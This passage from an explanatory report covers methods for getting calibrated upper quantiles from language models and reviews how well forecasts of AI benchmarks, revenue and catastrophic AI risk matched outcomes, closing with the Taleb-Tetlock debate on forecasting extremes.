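The theory also implies that language models should state calibrated medians, a prediction that Epstein and colleagues did not test. With *b* at 0.65, a stated median would be between the 32.5th and 67.5th percentiles of the full distribution, but these errors cancel, so half of all outcomes would still exceed the stated medians. A stated 95th percentile would be between about the 62nd and 97th percentiles, and on average about 21% of outcomes would exceed it. The Freeciv results roughly fit this pattern of calibrated medians and badly calibrated upper quantiles, but the measles results do not, because their medians were also far too low.

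### Asking the same question many times

If the theory holds, a user can recover the full distribution by repeating the question. Suppose the user asks for the *p*-quantile many times, and a slice starts at probability *I*. The model's answer is then the quantile at level

*I* + *bp*

of the full distribution. Since *I* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 − *b*, it falls below (1 − *b*)*p* in a share *p* of the replies. The *p*-quantile of all the answers is therefore at level

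(1 − *b*)*p* + *bp* = *p*,

which is the level the user wanted. The *b* cancels out, so the user doesn't need to know it.

In the storm example with *σ* = 1, the correct 95th percentile is 52. A model with *b* = 0.65 would give answers from about 13 to 63, with a median of about 23. Averaging many answers would remove the randomness but leave the estimate far too low. The 95th percentile of the answers, however, would be 52. With 20 replies, this estimate would typically be within about 2 percentage points of the 95% level.

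The method depends on strong assumptions. The slices must vary independently from one reply to the next. If a model repeats nearly the same upper limit every time, asking again adds almost nothing. The full distribution must also be right. If a model's information about storms is out of date, repeated questions will recover an out-of-date distribution. Epstein and colleagues prove the result mathematically but did not test it on their questions. They also describe a related method that samples many answers and adjusts the randomness of the model's output until coverage is right, but they did not test it because of its cost.

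### Reading the probabilities of tokens

A method that takes less computation uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Epstein and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer with only the power of ten, as a whole number, and collected the 20 most likely tokens with their probabilities. They rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, then selected numbers, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passed the target. The range ran from the lowest selected number to the highest.

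The table compares this method with the ranges GPT-4o-mini stated and with conformal correction, which widens ranges using past errors. Lower interval scores are better.

| Stated level | Coverage, stated range | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated range | Interval score, token probabilities | Interval score, conformal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
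| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Using token probabilities greatly improved coverage but worsened the interval score at 90%, evidently because the penalty for wider intervals outweighed the gain from additional hits. Coverage also stopped rising at about 90%, perhaps because a list of 20 tokens leaves out the most extreme answers.

The scores also indicate how large the errors were. For a 99% range, each power of ten by which the true value falls outside the range adds 200 to the score. If the scores are in powers of ten, as the paper's main formula implies, GPT-4o-mini's misses were about three powers of ten outside its stated ranges on average.

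The method works only when the developer provides enough token probabilities, and the developers of the other two main models did not. It also builds the range from the most likely numbers instead of leaving out equal shares of probability at each end, so the top of the range is not a 95th percentile. To find the 95th percentile, a user would have to add up the probabilities from the lowest number upwards until they reach 95%.

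### Conformal correction

Conformal correction needs a set of past questions with known answers, which statisticians call a calibration set. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a range on each calibration question.
2. Measure how far the true value was outside the range. If it was inside, record its distance to the nearer limit as a negative number.
3. Sort these *n* distances from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Here *α* is the share of misses allowed.
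4. Move both limits of every new range outwards by that distance.

Suppose the model's range is 10^3 to 10^5. The distance is 3 if the answer is 10^8 and −1 if it is 10^4. The method works because the distance for a new question from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of distances. With 99 calibration questions, the new distance has a 1 in 100 chance of being the largest of the 100. Widening every range by the largest calibration distance therefore gives at least 99% coverage.

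With fewer than 99 calibration questions, the required position is beyond the end of the list, so the method can't guarantee 99% coverage with a finite range. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 questions, and a 90% guarantee needs at least nine. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that might have arisen. With exactly 99 questions, about one set in twenty would give true coverage below 97%.

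Epstein and colleagues used 500 separate questions for calibration, and coverage on the test questions was then close to the stated level for every model. The average interval score fell by 25% at 90%, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. (The paper's abstract gives 54%, but its table of scores implies 59% at the 99% level.)

The correction adds the same number of powers of ten to every range. The range for the force of a tennis serve widens as much as the range for the weight of all the ants on Earth, although a model probably knows much more about tennis. The ranges are therefore right on average but may be too wide on easy questions and too narrow on hard ones.

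The two-sided guarantee also doesn't apply to the upper limit alone. Someone who cares about bad outcomes should measure only how far each true value was above or below the stated 95th percentile and move only that limit. This needs just 19 calibration questions and can lower a limit that was too high.

Conformal correction's coverage guarantee fails if new questions differ from the calibration set. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), which predicts storm-related power cuts with this method, calls overall coverage a weak guarantee when the new data differ from the old in a known way. One response is to calibrate each type of case separately, but each type then needs enough past cases. The calibration cases must also be separate from the model's training data, because a model's errors are usually smaller on that data than on new cases.

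Forecasters who get frequent outcomes can keep updating the correction. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) adjusts the 5th and 95th percentiles of AI weather forecasts as results come in, aiming for 90% coverage over the whole sequence. This greatly improved calibration without worsening the CRPS. But misses can still cluster during unusual weather even when long-run coverage is on target, and the method is of little use for a question that will take ten years to resolve.

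### Reading quantiles from internal states

A developer with access to a model's internal activations can estimate the quantiles of its answers before it writes one. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, gave series of numbers to Llama-2-7B, an older open model, and had it predict the next number 100 times for each series. They trained a small network (a probe) to predict seven quantiles of those 100 answers from the model's activations.

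On artificial data, the probe's 50% ranges contained 48% to 53% of the model's own answers, its 90% ranges contained 90.5% to 91.3%, and its 95% ranges contained 95.4% to 96.1%. The probe therefore reproduced the middle and the tails of the model's distribution well. A separate probe for the mean was about as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 sampled answers and took much less computation.

The probes did less well on unfamiliar data. When Piskorz and colleagues trained and tested a probe on the same collection of real series, its 90% ranges contained 88.5% of the model's answers. This fell to 82.1% on kinds of series missing from the training data, and to 67.7% when they trained the probe only on artificial data.

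All these figures measure how closely the probe matches the model's answers, not how well it predicts later values in the series. A perfect probe would recover the model's own distribution, including any overprecision. If 20% of real outcomes exceed the 95th percentile of a model's sampled answers, 20% will also exceed a perfect probe's estimate of that percentile. Probes can therefore replace repeated sampling and use less compute, but the developer would still have to correct their quantiles against real outcomes.

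## Forecasts of AI progress and AI risk

Nobody has a long record of forecasting AI. The forecasts with known outcomes mostly concern quantities such as benchmark scores, computing power and revenue, usually no more than a few years ahead. Medians are easy to find in these records, but data on how often outcomes exceeded the forecast 95th percentile are rare. The most important forecasts, the probabilities of an AI catastrophe, have no outcomes to compare them with.

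### One benchmark, several forecasts

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, paid for forecasts of the best scores that AI models would reach on four benchmarks. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, gave a probability distribution for June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of high-school math contest problems. The best model at the time solved about 7% of them.

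The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the best score was 50.3%. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us*, a blog post on these contests, the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. If they gave such a score a chance of 5% or less and their distribution was roughly normal, the outcome was more than eight standard deviations above their median. The best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects, was also far into the upper tail, at 68% compared with a forecast of 57%.

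The platform limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter in 2021, which may have caused part of the problem. One forecaster later estimated a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the MMLU score without the limit. But he was 90% sure that the MATH score would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. A separate forecasting group used a tool without such limits, and the MATH score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

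Later forecasts of the same benchmark were much better. Steinhardt (2023) reviewed several of them, including his own, in *AI forecasting two years in*. Others came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The table's outcome for the end of 2024 is the 94.8% recorded in Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

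| Forecaster | Target date | Median | 95th percentile | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | probably under 20% | 50.3% |
| XPT experts on AI, 2022 | 2024 | 80% | 95% | 94.8% |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 2024 | 80.7% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

Steinhardt and the experts had almost the same median but different tails. In August 2023, the Metaculus community gave the final score a 15% chance of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance of exceeding Steinhardt's. Steinhardt attributes the difference to his practice at calibration and says that most novices underestimate how wide their intervals need to be. The final score was below both percentiles, but only just below the experts'. No score can exceed 100%, so an upper quantile on this benchmark could not be very far off once the median had reached 80%.

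The superforecasters' first-round 95th percentile for 2024 was only 55%, but by June 2023 the best score was already 69.6%. Steinhardt explains that they had not taken account of Minerva, the model that had just reached 50.3%. Someone who thinks the record is 7% and gives a 95th percentile of 55% has allowed for a very large jump. The superforecasters' main mistake was therefore about where AI stood at the time, and thinking harder about extreme outcomes would not necessarily have corrected it.

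Steinhardt's central estimates for June 2023 also did well. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Two results are weak evidence of calibration, however, and the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

### Medians and tails in the XPT

The XPT asked participants for five quantiles of each continuous quantity, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

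| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The figures in the table are presumably the chances each group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. If so, a figure below 5% means the outcome was beyond the group's 95th percentile (or, for a date, before its 5th). This happened on one of the four questions for the superforecasters and on none for the experts. Every figure is below 50%, so progress was faster than both groups' median forecasts on all four questions.

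The experts' tails therefore look better calibrated than their medians, the reverse of the pattern for ice-sheet experts, but four questions are far too few to establish this. Even if outcomes exceeded the experts' 95th percentiles a quarter of the time, five times as often as they should, there would be a 32% chance that none would do so in four questions.

The resolution of the MATH question is also uncertain. A score of 94.8% would be almost exactly the experts' 95th percentile, which doesn't fit a probability of 21.4%. The institute may have used a lower score or combined the individual forecasts differently. Rules for such questions vary, and readers of Steinhardt's review argued about whether a score counts if the model used a calculator.

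*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that the price of computing power was also already outside the XPT superforecasters' 90% interval when the post appeared. On green technology, participants expected too much progress. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The low forecasts for AI benchmarks therefore did not reflect a general pessimism about technology.

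Individual participants also did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but still did not clearly beat the trend formula.

### Many misses with one cause

Forecasts of different AI benchmarks make poor independent tests because a single advance can raise many scores at once. The Minerva paper raised the best published MATH score from about 7% to 50% a day before the 2022 deadline. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the Hypermind forecasters' median would have been too high instead of far too low.

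If the XPT's four AI outcomes were independent, all four would exceed calibrated medians only 6% of the time, so seeing this happen would be fairly good evidence that the medians were too low. The chance would rise to 20% if the outcomes were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, and to 50% if a single cause determined all four.

The same problem affects comparisons between years. Forecasters were too low on MATH and MMLU in 2022 and on several language benchmarks in the XPT, but language models improved faster than expected throughout this period. The record is consistent with a general tendency to expect too little progress, but also with a single bad surprise, from language models, that forecasters took a few years to adjust to.

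### A pooled test that can miss bad tails

The Metaculus tournament covers more kinds of quantity. Its pooled forecasts looked calibrated, although they were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and publications. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyzed 69 of the tournament's 111 questions, with forecasts from six months to more than six years ahead.

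He checked overall calibration by measuring the largest gap between the expected and actual share of outcomes below any point in the forecast distributions. With 69 questions, the test rejects calibration only if this gap is at least about 16 percentage points. The forecasts could therefore pass even if fourteen outcomes exceeded the 95th percentile, instead of the expected three or four.

Prieto found that when forecasters overestimated progress, the outcome was more often below their 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median. For a calibrated forecaster, only a fifth of the outcomes below the median should be below the 10th percentile. If about half of all 69 outcomes were below the median, roughly 17 or more were below the 10th percentile, compared with an expected seven. The forecasts were about right at the centre but gave much too low a probability to very slow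 progress.

Prieto describes the biggest misses as real failures, not cases in which a paper appeared just before the deadline. But some of the questions had little to do with AI progress. Those about the world's fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly concern machines that scientists use for simulations. Calibration on such questions may be weak evidence of how well a forecaster can predict what AI models will be able to do.

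### The AI Digest survey for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, gives both medians and the coverage of individual intervals. At around the beginning of 2025, 421 people forecast several quantities for the end of the year, and some also gave 80% intervals. The research group Epoch AI published these results:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
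|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

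Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 906 intervals contained the outcome, which is close to the correct 80% and much better than the usual laboratory result. But respondents gave intervals for only 37% of their answers, and those who did may have been unusually careful. With only seven outcomes, a different year could also have produced a very different figure. Epoch revised the OSWorld result upwards after publishing, and its coverage figure may still be based on the old result.

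An accurate median did not guarantee calibrated intervals. The group's median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but nearly a quarter of the individual intervals missed the outcome. The median was accurate partly by luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median about 30% too low, and those made afterwards had a median about 10% too high. Combining the two sets brought the overall median close to the outcome.

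Respondents underestimated revenue the most. They saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date; the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Raising the median forecast by the same ratio would give about $22 billion, which is still far too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They underestimated it even though they expected rapid progress, with half of them predicting that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

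Epoch does not give separate counts for outcomes above and below the intervals. Since the median revenue forecast was about half the outcome, most of the 42% of revenue intervals that missed the outcome were probably too low. If so, revenue exceeded people's upper limits up to four times as often as it should have.

A few forecasts of RE-Bench scores were impossible because they exceeded 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on its tasks. Surveys could prevent this kind of error by stating such limits next to the question, but that would not make anyone better at judging tails.

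Respondents also gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high". OpenAI did raise the rating, and Epoch concludes that forecasters underestimated this risk. The respondents' written reasons support that conclusion, because many did not expect models to give novices meaningful help. The outcome alone does not support it, since events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten.

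### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and often asks respondents for quartiles as well as medians. Two of the survey's questions about 2026 already have results.

The first concerns LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, so the best score for 2026 will be at least that high. The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. One reader pointed out that the test set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the median forecast for 2026 amounted to about two.

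The other question concerns the 80% time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

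The question is about the longest horizon any model has achieved, so the outcome cannot fall and will certainly be above the public's median in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since May, so it will very probably be above the other two medians too.

These early results may make forecasters look worse than they are. When forecasters predict the best score by a deadline, a new model can prove a forecast too low months in advance, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until the deadline passes. A list of forecasts that events have already contradicted will therefore consist almost entirely of underestimates, even if the full set is calibrated. A fair count isn't possible until all the 2026 questions have resolved.

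LEAP's quartiles are also too close to the centre to test a 95th percentile. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee in 2026, and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. LEAP does include one question about a more extreme quantile. The median forecaster in every group gave a 5% chance that, by the end of 2027, three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each have reported a value of at least $10 billion. Testing LEAP's tails would require many questions like this.

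### Probabilities of catastrophe

The XPT's best-known results are estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a catastrophe, meaning the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100, and the chance of extinction at 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median.

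Other skilled forecasters disagree even more. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* compared the superforecasters' 2.13% with the 25% chance of a hostile AI takeover by 2100 estimated by 13 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record. The two questions differ in their definitions and conditions, but probably not by enough to explain a nearly twelvefold gap.

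No record can show which group is right. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, partly to identify accurate short-term forecasters whose long-term estimates might deserve more trust. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation in the XPT between people's accuracy on resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would have left the XPT's risk estimates much as they were. The accuracy scores were also noisy because only 38 questions had resolved, and this noise would hide a weak relationship.

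The XPT instead rewarded people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, and two colleagues had described this method, called reciprocal scoring, earlier that year in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022). Teams of highly accurate forecasters each predict another team's median estimate, so they can get feedback within days on a question about 2100. The researchers acknowledge that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared misconception. If every team's 95th percentile is too low in the same way, reciprocal scoring will not detect the error.

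### How to combine and score very small probabilities

The choice between a median and a mean matters far more for tiny probabilities than for benchmark scores. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was one in a million, but the highest answer in the first round was 21.9%. If all 80 superforecasters answered, that answer alone would add about 0.27 percentage points to the group's mean, more than 2,700 times the median. Readers could therefore think the whole group was worried if they saw only the mean, or miss that anyone was worried if they saw only the median.

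Some superforecasters gave an answer of exactly zero. Whether this is a serious error depends on the score. For an event that happens, Karger and colleagues define the Brier score as twice the square of one minus the stated probability, and the logarithmic score as the natural logarithm of that probability. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a chance of one in a thousand, a second gives it one in a million and a third gives it zero. If the event happens, their scores are as follows:

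| Stated probability | Brier score (0 is best, 2 is worst) | Logarithmic score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.996 | −6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.000 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 2 | minus infinity |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the three answers, while the logarithmic score separates them clearly. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer the logarithmic score for existential risks. If the event does not happen, however, the logarithmic scores for one in a thousand and one in a million differ by only about 0.001, so a forecaster could go a very long time without a careless estimate noticeably hurting their score.

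Some researchers want to penalise underestimates of catastrophic risks more heavily than overestimates, because an underestimate could do more harm. Karger and colleagues object that this would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They propose collecting honest probabilities and letting decision-makers weigh the harm from each kind of error afterwards.

### How the question changes the answer

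People's estimates of tiny probabilities are unstable. Karger and colleagues cite work by Kahneman and Tversky showing that people give too much weight to a remote possibility when a question draws attention to it, and may otherwise ignore it. A survey about extinction draws attention to extinction, so its estimates of the risk could be too high for this reason alone.

Their first remedy is to ask forecasters for quantiles instead of probabilities, such as the number of deaths that has a 1% or 0.1% chance of being exceeded. Laboratory evidence gives reasons for caution. Alpert and Raiffa's students hardly distinguished a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance when choosing values, and asking for probabilities at fixed values has usually produced better calibration.

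Another remedy is to divide a catastrophe into steps with larger probabilities, which people have more experience with. If the catastrophe requires three events with chances of 20%, 25% and 10%, each conditional on the ones before, its overall chance is 0.5%. But errors multiply, so someone who overstates each step's probability by half will overstate the final probability by a factor of about 3.4. The total will be too low if the steps leave out any route to the catastrophe.

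Dividing a question into parts can change the answer even when the parts are logically equivalent to the whole. Tversky and Koehler found that people may give an event a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give to the separate ways it could happen. Karger and colleagues suggest checking for such contradictions and having forecasters practice in simulated worlds, where they could learn what a 0.5% chance looks like. These checks are useful when there are no outcomes to compare forecasts with, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

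In a survey at the end of the XPT, for example, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that AI would transform the economy by 2070, defined as world output in one year exceeding its previous record by more than 15%. Entering the superforecasters' forecasts of computing costs, spending and efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a chance of about 35%. A client who asked only for those inputs and used the model would therefore have arrived at a probability about nine times as high as the direct forecast. The superforecasters may reject the model, which also depends on assumptions they did not supply.

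Definitions can matter just as much. The same superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060, but only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that is cheap and can fully substitute for human labour or has comparable economic effects. These answers could be consistent because the second description is more demanding, but calling both "AGI" would make the group appear to contradict itself.

In surveys, AI researchers' forecasts change with the form of the question even when the definition stays the same. Grace and colleagues found a median of 17 years with one question format and 34 with another, a gap large enough to affect estimates of near-term risk. If the chance is the same each year, a median of 17 years implies about a 33% chance within ten years, while a median of 34 implies about 18%.

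LEAP combines the two forms. Respondents estimate the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and then the year, assuming that this happens. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, so experts see less than an even chance by 2050. The next table multiplies the experts' conditional probabilities by 80%.

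| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall probability therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate, because the product of two group medians need not equal the median of the individual products, but an upper quantile moves even more. The overall probability stays below 95% until at least 2100, so these answers put the 95th percentile at an unknown date in 2100 or later.

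### Taleb and Tetlock on the value of forecasting extremes

Taleb and Tetlock disagree about whether such probabilities are worth estimating at all. In 2013 they started a joint paper on their differences but never completed it.

Taleb and his co-authors argue that single forecasts of fat-tailed quantities, such as deaths in a pandemic, are misleading. A few enormous outcomes dominate the mean, which may be infinite, so a typical outcome is a poor guide to the expected harm. Questions in forecasting tournaments are mostly about whether an event will happen by a certain date, and answering them well does not show that someone can judge how bad the worst cases would be. On this view, governments should spend less effort on predicting shocks and more on making institutions able to survive them.

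Tetlock and his co-authors reply that estimating probabilities and preparing for extremes are compatible. Karger and colleagues point out that protecting institutions against every extreme risk would be very expensive, so governments have to set priorities. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 prevents a hundred times as much expected harm as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, if the two disasters are equally bad. A government that refuses to state probabilities will still act as if some risks were more likely than others, and nobody can check its assumptions.

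This does not answer Taleb's point that a good estimate of an event's probability can go with a bad estimate of its expected harm. Suppose three forecasters agree that there is a 1% chance of a pandemic with more than 10 million deaths, and that deaths beyond this level follow a Pareto distribution. They differ only about the exponent:

| Exponent | Average deaths if the pandemic passes 10 million | Contribution to expected deaths |
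|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 million | 200,000 |
| 1.5 | 30 million | 300,000 |
| 1.1 | 110 million | 1.1 million |

If a tournament scored forecasters only on whether deaths exceed 10 million, all three would get the same score, although the highest estimate of expected harm is more than five times the lowest. Errors in the probability matter too. If the correct chance is 0.1% instead of 1%, each forecaster's estimate of harm is ten times too high, which is a larger factor than the one between the highest and lowest estimates in the table.

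The objection is weaker for human extinction, which has only one level of severity, than for catastrophe as the XPT defines it, which covers everything from the deaths of a tenth of humanity to the deaths of everyone. Asking about several thresholds partly solves this problem by giving a rough indication of severity. The superforecasters' medians of 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction.

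Karger and colleagues also defend forecasting by citing economic modelling by Millner and Heyen, in which policymakers could make do with repeated short-term forecasts instead of long-term ones, as long as they could adjust their decisions when new data arrived. This is reassuring for risks that grow slowly and visibly, but much less so if the first clear sign of danger is an irreversible catastrophe, the case that worries Taleb most.

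Many decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. A government that cares only about expected costs should adopt it if that chance is above 0.02%. People who put the chance at 0.4% and people who put it at 3% should therefore both support the measure, and settling their disagreement would not change the decision. If credible estimates ranged from one in a million to 1%, the decision would depend on which estimate was right, and no existing forecasting record could show that.
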